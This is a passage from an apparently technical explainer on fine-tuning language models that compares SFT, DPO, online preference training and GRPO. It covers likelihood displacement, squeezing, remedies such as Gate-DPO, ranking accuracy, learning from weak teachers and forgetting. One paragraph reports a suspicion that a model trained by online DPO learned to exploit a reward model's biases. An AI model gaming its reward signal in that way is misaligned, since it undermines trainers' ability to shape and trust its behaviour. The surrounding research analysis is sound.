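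*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the prompt asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers reach the correct figure of 12 minutes in slightly different words, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. After DPO, the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected answer from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them had widened, so DPO had succeeded by its own measure, but the model had become extremely unlikely to write either answer.

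Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They consider it benign when the probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. Their simplest setting used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a single token as the answer. They gave each model some SFT on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved the probability to harmless variants of "Yes", such as the word with a space in front.

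Training on a comparison between two negative answers can produce a positive one because the negative answers share features. Suppose one feature marks agreement or disagreement and another marks emphasis. "No" has the features (1, 0.5), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", training follows the difference between them, (0, −0.5). The disagreement feature cancels, so training only makes emphatic answers less likely. Each unit step lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.5 and that of "No" by 0.25, and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", then after ten steps they are 0.58, 0.006 and 0.41. The features are invented, but Razin and colleagues prove a general version for single tokens. The chosen token tends to lose more probability the more closely its vector in the model's last layer aligns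 with that of the rejected token.

The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those cases, a second model chose the better refusal. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates also fell similarly on test prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off against helpfulness cannot explain the result.

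In the clock question, the equivalent mistake would be to collect pairs in which both answers admit ignorance and one is slightly better phrased. Such pairs provide no signal against inventing names, and training on them could make the model admit ignorance less often. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless.

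### Pushing down an unlikely answer

A second mechanism worsens the problem when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes a unit step against the last one. This reverses an SFT step on that token, so its logit falls by 0.99 and each of the other logits rises by its token's probability. The most likely token's logit therefore rises most, and the probabilities become about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about 0.10 in probability, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, because the last token started with only 0.01.

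Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect, and Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, sets out when it occurs. In a simple model where only the last layer changes, a step against a token always lowers that token's probability and always raises that of the most likely other token. The effect is stronger when the probability is already concentrated on a few tokens, and when the token being pushed down is less likely. A step against the most likely token instead spreads the probability out, and in the example it would give about 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.01.

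DPO pairs every step against a rejected answer with a step towards a chosen one. Where both steps act on the same context, the terms that cause squeezing cancel, as they did with separate logits. Suppose the chosen answer is "I don't know who built it" and the rejected one begins "I believe it was". Both start with "I", so the combined step on the second token raises "don't" and lowers "believe". From the third token onwards, the contexts differ. After "I believe", training pushes down "it", and no step towards a chosen token balances this. Once "it" has become rare in that position, further steps mostly add probability to whichever token is already most likely there. Shared parameters can then carry the change to similar contexts, including those in the chosen answer.

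The single-token experiments with "No" and "Never" show that similarity alone can lower the chosen answer's probability. Squeezing cannot explain these results, because both tokens follow the same prompt. With longer answers, both mechanisms can operate at once.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the combined result in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using HH-RLHF dialogues. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen replies by 11.9 and that of the rejected replies by 26.4, and raised that of the model's own most likely output by 5.9. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that take images as well as text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already avoids. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected answer can remain disproportionately large. The paper concludes that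 preference optimisation itself is sound and that the problem is leaving this push unregulated.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave out pairs whose answers the model represents too similarly. Razin and colleagues devised a score for this similarity, based on the vectors the model computes at each token before it produces logits. In one test, they ranked pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability when the two answers in each pair were more similar. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted this loss. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop in refusals.

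A trainer can also add an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics. NVIDIA did the same, and filtered the chosen answers with a reward model so that the extra term would not train the model on poor ones. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term also stopped the decline, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

Other methods adjust the training update according to how much better the chosen answer is. *MaPPO* multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by the difference between the two rewards, which is only 0.04 for the printer question. After training with this loss, the chosen solution had a log-probability of −10.4, slightly higher than at the start. The rejected solution was also correct, but its log-probability still fell to −321.1, so the method did not protect all good answers.

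NVIDIA instead trained the model's margin to match the reward gap, a method it calls reward-aware preference optimisation. Three rounds of this after DPO raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 61.7% to 79.9%. The first round alone reached 78.2%. The reward-aware stage also used about twice as many preference examples as the DPO stage, so the new loss may not account for all of the gain.

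Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, reduces the push only when the rejected answer is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a gate:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens of the rejected answer. When s is 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and training is almost the same as ordinary DPO. At 0.10 the gate is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. The table gives their results for Pythia-410M, as changes in log-probability since SFT.

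| Method | What it changes | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | Includes rejected answers in the earlier SFT | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | Reduces the rejected part for all pairs alike | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | Aims at a fixed margin | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Ties the reward to a fixed target | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
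| Gate-DPO | Reduces the push against unlikely answers | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The two methods with the largest margins severely damaged the chosen and unrelated answers, so a large margin is a poor sign of healthy training. A gate is not essential, since Cal-DPO made the chosen answers more likely without one. All the results in the table come from a very small model and 5,000 pairs. Mouiche and Bahi report similar benefits from gating in three other models, two of them with 7 billion parameters, and say the gated versions also did consistently better when judges compared answers. All of these models are far smaller than NVIDIA's.

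### How often tuned models rank a pair correctly

Models trained on preferences often give the worse answer in a pair a higher probability than the better one. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher probability. Most of the open models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four tuned models scored 40% to 42%. Length partly explains these low scores, because preferred answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. After a correction for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%, not much better than guessing.

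Chen and colleagues used the optimum formula to calculate what perfect training would achieve from the same reference models. Even perfect training would not always reach 100%, because a strong preference in the reference model can outweigh the raters' majority. The four models still fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the typical figure for perfect training.

DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking because its loss measures improvement over the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −30. The margin, which is how much training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, has to exceed 30 before the chosen answer becomes more likely. With a β of 0.1, the loss at that point has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, and the weight on each step from 0.5 to 0.05, so the pair has little effect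 on training by the time its ranking changes. The "reward accuracy" that DPO software reports doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts the pair as correct as soon as the margin is above zero.

SFT on the preferred answers did not significantly raise ranking accuracy either, so these figures are not a reason to train on target answers instead. They also don't show that preference training fails to improve what users see, because users see answers sampled from the model, and these will almost never match either answer in a stored pair. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges prefer a model's answers rose together early in training, while the model was still close to the reference, but later moved in opposite directions. For the clock question, a trainer should therefore sample fresh answers and count how many admit ignorance.

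### Does SFT also learn a reward?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT is a special case of the reward learning in DPO. They begin with the goal of matching an expert's behaviour while staying close to the reference model. They turn this into a search for a reward function, in which each candidate reward comes with the language model that would be optimal for it under the KL penalty. That inner problem has the solution derived above, so a log-ratio between the model and its reference can stand in for the reward. If total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, measures the match with the expert, what remains is:

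maximise the average of β log p(y | x) − terms that training treats as constant

The average is over the expert's demonstrations, so this is ordinary SFT. On this view, SFT raises the implicit reward of every demonstrated answer, while DPO raises that of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

The algebra is a useful reminder that target answers also express a preference, but "special case" overstates what it proves. Any trained model is optimal for some reward, whether it was trained by SFT or another method, because we can always treat β log(p / p_ref) as that reward. The derivation also substitutes the identity for a function belonging to total variation, which is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½, and a log-ratio can fall outside that range. Wang and colleagues also assume a form for the initial reward that makes the starting model optimal by definition.

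The two methods also use the reference model differently. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, which therefore affects where training ends. In the SFT formula, the reference model is only a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. Wang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of SFT, since nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. The two kinds of training are therefore not interchangeable even though they share a formula for the reward, and that formula doesn't add the information about rejected answers that a single target lacks.

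They suggest taking smaller SFT steps. They tested this with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by lowering the SFT learning rate below its usual value before applying DPO. In the largest improvement, the final model's win rate against a baseline rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. This result is better evidence for smaller SFT steps than for the theory that prompted them, because smaller steps could help for many reasons, including less forgetting of what the model had already learned.

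## Does the gain come from the comparison or from the model's own answers?

Preference training usually differs from SFT in two ways. It compares answers instead of copying a target, and the answers often come from the model being trained. People preferred Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained summariser to a supervised one, but either difference could have produced that gain. Comparing ordinary SFT with RLHF cannot show which one did, because the two methods differ in both ways.

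| | Answers from another source | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Ordinary SFT | SFT on the model's own best samples |
| A comparison | Off-policy DPO | Online DPO or RLHF |

"Off-policy" means that a person or another model wrote the training answers. SFT on the model's own best samples is often called rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the trainer keeps those that pass a test or score highest. Answers that the model wrote before training began fall between the two columns, because they become less typical of the model as it changes.

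Pang and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to mathematics problems, and SFT on the correct solutions did better than DPO alone. The gain therefore does not always come from the comparison.

### The online loop

Online DPO samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them with a reward model, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. It then uses DPO to update the model on these pairs, and repeats the process with new answers from the updated model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, draw 25 answers per prompt and pair the top-ranked one with the bottom-ranked one.

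RLHF runs the same cycle but uses the score of every sampled answer instead of forming pairs. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common for tasks with checkable answers, does the same. It subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so training makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

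The cycle works only if the model samples a good answer. In the clock question, B (admitting ignorance) starts with a probability of 0.10, so the chance of getting at least one B is 93% with 25 samples and 57% with eight. If B had a probability of 0.001, the chance with 25 samples would be only 2.5%.

Sampling from the model also supplies rejected answers that are worth lowering. Suppose another model has its own favourite invented reply, D, which this model gives with a probability of only 0.0001. With separate logits, the effect of one comparison step in favour of B depends on which answer is rejected:

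| Rejected answer | Its starting probability | B afterwards | A afterwards | X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (B's logit rises alone) | – | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| D, another model's invention | 0.0001 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| A, this model's invention | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| X, rambling | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Removing D altogether would free only 0.0001 of probability for the other answers, so training on the pair with D in effect just raises B. In a real model, lowering D can still do harm through shared parameters and the squeezing effect, but it does almost nothing to correct the errors that users see.

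The model's errors change during training, but a stored set of pairs doesn't. In the two-feature version of the clock example, suppose every pair compares a B answer with a randomly sampled failure. At the start, eight out of nine failures are rambling. Pairs collected then keep correcting rambling long after the model has stopped doing it. Pairs collected afresh during training contain the model's current failures, and by the twentieth step about nine in ten of those are invented names.

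| Pairs | B after 20 steps | A after 20 steps | X after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected once, before training | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Collected afresh at every step | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

### When a comparison points the same way as SFT

For fresh answers, the choice between a target and a comparison matters less than one might expect. Let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y), which is the direction of an SFT step on answer y. Averaged over answers that the model itself samples, g is zero:

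Σ p(y) × g(y) = Σ gradient of p(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

SFT on unselected samples from the model therefore teaches it nothing on average, and any learning has to come from the selection. Suppose a scorer sorts the samples into good and bad, and a share s of them is good. Writing g(good) and g(bad) for the averages over the two groups, we have s × g(good) + (1 − s) × g(bad) = 0. A comparison step is then:

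g(good) − g(bad) = g(good) / (1 − s)

On average, training on a comparison between a freshly sampled good answer and a freshly sampled bad one moves the model in exactly the same direction as SFT on the good answer alone. The step is 1.1 times as long when 10% of the samples are good and 10 times as long when 90% are. SFT therefore slows down as the model improves, while the comparison continues to push the model away from its remaining errors.

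The equality requires every pair to have the same weight and the scorer to give all answers within a group the same score. It fails for stored pairs, finely graded scores and answers the model didn't generate. Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats a demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. If the loss is linear in the margin, the updates that make the model's own samples less likely average to zero, so SPIN reduces to ordinary SFT.

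### Comparisons between weak answers

So a comparison should matter most when the answers are not fresh samples from the model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in which both answers in a pair are worse than what the model can already write. They first defined "better" as having more bold section headings, which are easy to count and control. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such headings per answer.

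| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers reduced the number of sections the model wrote towards three. DPO, with the same answers preferred over two-section ones, raised the number far above any in the training data. The controls show that this increase came from preferring the answer with more sections, since reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing.

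At 81 sections, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. The preference pairs favoured more sections but didn't specify how many were enough. A target answer does specify a number, but the model follows it only roughly, since SFT on answers with nine sections overshot to 24.6.

For general quality, Geng and colleagues took the preference dataset UltraFeedback, removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The smaller model's average over eight benchmarks started at 57.8. It fell to 54.0 with SFT on the chosen answers and rose to 59.0 with DPO on the pairs. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts. Its answers were used as the chosen ones and the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones, so the chosen answers could not be better than the best the 8-billion-parameter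 model could already produce.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on weaker models' chosen answers | 56.1 |
| DPO on weaker models' pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |

The gains from DPO are small here, at 0.6 and 0.4 points, and most of the difference between the methods comes from SFT making the model worse. SFT caused a loss even when the training data was the model's own answers. The researchers generated these answers at a temperature of zero, so training on them concentrates the model's probability further on the wordings that were already most likely, whereas training on ordinary unselected samples should teach it nothing. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to these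 answers.

DPO improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT much more, a model which had not yet had preference training. The standard Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used only answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as the preferred one. Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official preference data. The labelling rule matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs.

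The averages make the chosen answers look weaker than they were on some subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, about the same as Tülu, but scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where Tülu scores 31.2. Tülu's 11-point gain there may therefore be ordinary learning from a model that is better at mathematics. This is a less likely explanation for the gains on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, because the models that supplied the chosen answers scored lower than Tülu. Answers from Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7, raised Tülu from 76.0 to 81.5, and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 66.2, raised it to 79.8.

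### Why the gap between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, a simple model that classifies a point by which side of a plane it falls on. Each classifier has a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. A student learns to prefer the labels of a more accurate teacher over those of a less accurate one. On average, each step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. That difference points partly in the correct direction, however inaccurate both teachers are.

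The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these errors are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so brief training helps the student more than it harms it.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but does not explain an improvement of six points. Suppose the student is 79.5% accurate and the teachers are 67% and 60% accurate, which correspond to cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 with the correct direction. If all the errors are perpendicular to one another, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy to only 79.6%, and training nearly four times as long lowers it to 79.0%. The gain may be larger with two language models from one family, because they probably share many errors, which the subtraction would cancel.

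### The same prompts as targets and as pairs

Geng and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO on the same prompts while varying the quality of the answers. They formed 21 sets of pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. DPO's results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the preferred answers added little once they were as good as those of the model being trained.

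SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger that model was. With the number of prompts fixed, DPO on answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved Tülu more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, since Tülu had already had SFT on strong answers and may have had little left to gain from more. DPO also needs two answers to each prompt where SFT needs one, though two small models take far less compute to run than one large one.

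SFT worked better than DPO when the trainer had excellent answers but no clearly worse ones to pair with them. DPO made Tülu worse when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, while SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved it. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell in these DPO runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement does the most harm when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

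### All four cells in one experiment

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran an experiment that covers every cell of the table. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had a model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer was the chosen one, and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score was the rejected one. For SFT, they used only the chosen answer.

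They trained EuroLLM-9B on its own answers and, separately, on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. The table shows how much EuroLLM-9B's benchmark score changed after training on all seven languages together, averaged here over those languages.

| | aya-3B's answers | EuroLLM-9B's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | −6.8 | 0.0 |
| DPO on the pair | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Changing from aya's answers to the model's own gained 6.8 points under SFT but only 0.2 under DPO. Changing from SFT to DPO gained 7.0 points with aya's answers but only 0.4 with the model's own. Either change alone avoided nearly all of the damage, and making both added little. This fits the algebra above, in which comparing fresh answers adds little to SFT on the good ones.

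Two features of the design complicate this reading. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO, so SFT may have done damage simply because it changed the model more. Also, aya-3B is a weaker model than EuroLLM-9B, so its answers differ from EuroLLM's in quality as well as origin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that origin, not quality, explains the difference, but testing that would require another source whose answers are as good as EuroLLM's.

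SFT did better than DPO in some cases, which the averages don't show. In Italian, SFT on the model's own best answers raised the score by 5.0 points, while DPO lowered it by 1.3. In Danish the gains were nearly equal, at 1.3 points for SFT and 1.1 for DPO. But when Zhang and colleagues trained aya-3B on its own answers, SFT lowered the score by between 3.0 and 10.6 points in every language, while DPO kept it within about half a point of where it started. Evidently, SFT can still lower a model's score even when the model's own answers are filtered first.

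On open-ended questions, DPO had a larger effect. With Qwen3.6 as the judge and a correction for length, EuroLLM-9B's answers after DPO beat the original model's between 53.8% and 58.4% of the time, depending on the language. A second judge, Magistral, also favoured the trained model in all seven languages. However, Magistral rated aya-3B's answers slightly worse after DPO in English and Danish.

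### SFT on fresh answers

None of those runs refreshed the answers during training. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, which used SFT to try to shorten the written reasoning of models that could already solve mathematics problems. The model answers each question in a batch several times, and a program keeps every answer that is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. The model is then trained for one SFT step on the kept answers before it answers the next batch.

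Zhao and colleagues derive this procedure by simplifying GRPO. They remove the KL penalty, stop dividing by the standard deviation, stop subtracting the average reward, and set the reward to one for answers that are both correct and short and zero for all others. This leaves the SFT gradient on the rewarded answers. Dropping the average reward matters least of these changes. The average reward multiplies g(y), which averages zero over the model's own samples, so dropping it affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction.

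On-policy SFT cut the reasoning length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. ThinkPrune, a reinforcement learning method with the same kind of reward, reached 56.8% with 2,806 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, on-policy SFT cut the length by 70% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

So SFT on fresh answers can at least match a method that also makes bad answers less likely. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of SFT's advantage to GRPO's penalty on correct answers that slightly exceed the length limit. But SFT also makes such answers less likely on average, since raising the probability of the short ones leaves less for the rest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems a likelier cause. It gives extra weight to questions where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail.

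To test whether it mattered how recently the model had written its training answers, they had it write and filter enough answers for 50 steps and then train on that fixed set, for seven rounds in total. The answers were always the model's own and never very old, but its reasoning became only modestly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

Accuracy also depended on sampling temperature. At 0.3 or 0.6, the reasoning became too short and accuracy dropped or collapsed. The zero-average rule may explain this, because it holds only for samples drawn at a temperature of 1. Samples drawn at a lower temperature over-represent the model's most likely answers, and repeated training on them makes those answers even more likely, whether or not they are better.

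### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

It is puzzling that the online loop helps when the scores come from a reward model. The reward model learns from the same human comparisons that DPO could use directly, so its scores on fresh answers add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that online training with a reward model and direct training with DPO lead to the same optimum if the reward model and the language model can represent the same rewards and training is exact.

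In practice the online route does better. Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that it helps most when the answers with the highest reward lie outside the stored preference data. Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. Both routes used DPO with the same starting model and settings, and the reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO was ahead by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they cut the number of comparisons. A second pass over the stored pairs did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online loop barely improved its results, so more data alone did not explain the advantage.

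Their explanation is that judging an answer is often easier to learn than writing one, which they call the generation-verification gap. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, but DPO has to build its reward from the probabilities of individual tokens, so it must learn how to write the answer directly. The online loop first learns the simpler reward model, then searches only among language models that score well under it.

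Several results agree with this account. Reward models that scored whole answers predicted held-out human preferences better than rewards built from token probabilities, although both started from the same model and used the same data. The whole-answer reward models were also better at picking the best of several new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the summariser, which suggests judging summaries is a fairly simple task.

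Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the advantage. When they limited summaries to two words, so that writing became nearly as simple as judging, online DPO gained at most about one percentage point. In another test they replaced preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To predict that score, a judge would more or less have to know the reference text, so judging became as hard as writing. Online DPO gave no improvement, while a second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one.

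These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so stored pairs cover them better and fresh samples add less. A reward model that cannot predict ROUGE-L will also label fresh samples badly, which would undermine online training under almost any theory.

The loop also depends on its judge in ordinary use. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B in Danish, online DPO left the score within 0.2 points of where it began, while offline DPO raised it by about 0.6. They suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases, which the loop rewards again in every round. They sampled only 16 answers per prompt and tried only one language, and they treat the result as suggestive.

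### Forgetting

Training on a new task often damages abilities that the model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and GRPO cause this damage. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO's reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted performance on the new task against performance on unrelated benchmarks. As the new ability improved, the old ones hardly changed with GRPO but declined substantially with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

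Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences, much as in the four-cell table. Their 1–0 REINFORCE method samples from the model but gives wrong answers a weight of zero, so it never lowers their probability directly. It kept old abilities and stayed near the starting model, as GRPO did. The offline methods did worse on both counts, with or without negative examples. Using the model's own answers therefore seems to matter more for forgetting than the comparison does. Howard Chen and colleagues also conclude in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) that on-policy data reduces forgetting.

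The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network trained to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. They measured forgetting on clothing recognition, which the network had also learned. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. It is unclear why it predicts forgetting so well. The size of the change in the model's parameters did not consistently predict forgetting.

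Many different distributions contain only good answers, and they lie at different distances from the starting model p. If the good answers have a total probability of Z under p, the nearest distribution, p_good, keeps them in their original proportions and divides each probability by Z. Any other distribution q over the good answers is further away:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_good) + log(1 / Z)

Suppose B's starting probability of 0.10 consists of 0.09 for one wording and 0.01 for another. A model that always admits ignorance, using the two wordings in their old proportions, has a divergence of 2.30. If the trainer's target always uses the rare wording, a model that copies it perfectly has a divergence of 4.61, although its answers are no more correct. Rejection sampling draws its targets from p_good, whereas a human writer can draw them from anywhere. (The formula puts the trained model first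 and Shenfeld and colleagues' measure puts the starting model first, so it illustrates their finding but does not prove it.)

If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its targets are close to that model's outputs. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labels that were closest to those outputs. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning had.

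For a language model, nobody can calculate the closest set of good answers, and rejection sampling fails when the model rarely produces one. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) starts from an expert's solution and moves it towards the model's own style. The method cuts the current version at a random point and has the model write the rest in its own words, with the expert's solution in its prompt. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text the model would be likely to write without that help. Ten rounds of this for each block of text produce the SFT targets. This takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, before training.

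Karan and colleagues compare this with on-policy self-distillation. It works like the distillation in NVIDIA's pipeline, except that the teacher is a copy of the same model that is also given the expert's solution. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions. They measure earlier abilities by the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics.

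| Training | Chemistry | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| SFT on the model's one-off rewrites of them | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| SFT on sampling-adjusted solutions | 66.0 | 58.6 |

The adjusted targets did best on both measures without using any rejected answers. On hard mathematics problems, they raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.5% to 49.5%. GRPO raised it to 45.7%, and SFT on the original solutions lowered it to 24.3%. The model's earlier abilities barely changed with either GRPO or the adjusted targets.

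The medical results were less favourable. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than the adjusted targets on new medical questions, at 46.6% against 45.8%, and every method caused considerable forgetting. The average score for earlier abilities fell from 59.7 to 51.6 with the adjusted targets and to 35.3 with plain SFT. The adjustment also has to suit the model being trained. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on solutions adjusted for Olmo, a model of about the same size, Qwen did much worse than with any other method.

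## Adding knowledge with target answers

Training on a model's own answers can only select among answers the model produces, and in practice none of these contain the real clockmaker's name. A target answer can contain the name even if the model would never write it.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. An event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss conveys one bit. If the real name starts with a probability of one in a million, a target that includes it conveys about 20 bits. A label that marks one of two answers as better conveys at most one bit on average, and only 0.47 if one answer had a 90% chance of being preferred. The gap is much smaller when the trainer wants B, the admission of ignorance, because B starts with a probability of 0.10 and a target for it conveys only 3.3 bits.

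Twenty yes-or-no labels could pick out one name from a million if each label eliminated half of the remaining names. A label comparing two sampled answers eliminates far fewer. For example, a label that ranks an invented name below "I don't know" eliminates only that name. The real name would appear in only about 1.6 of every 100,000 sets of 16 samples.

However, bits measure how surprising an answer is, regardless of whether it is true. A false name conveys as many bits as the real one, and SFT would teach it just as readily.

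Pairs that the model did not write itself are an exception. If a trainer finds the real name in the town's records and prefers it to an invented one, DPO takes an SFT step on an answer that contains the new fact. The knowledge comes from the text of the chosen answer, and the label adds at most one bit. Tülu's large gain in mathematics from Qwen's answers may have come partly from knowledge added in this way. DPO is an awkward way to teach a fact, though, because it can also reduce its loss by making the invented name less likely while the real one stays improbable.

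### What learning new facts does to old ones

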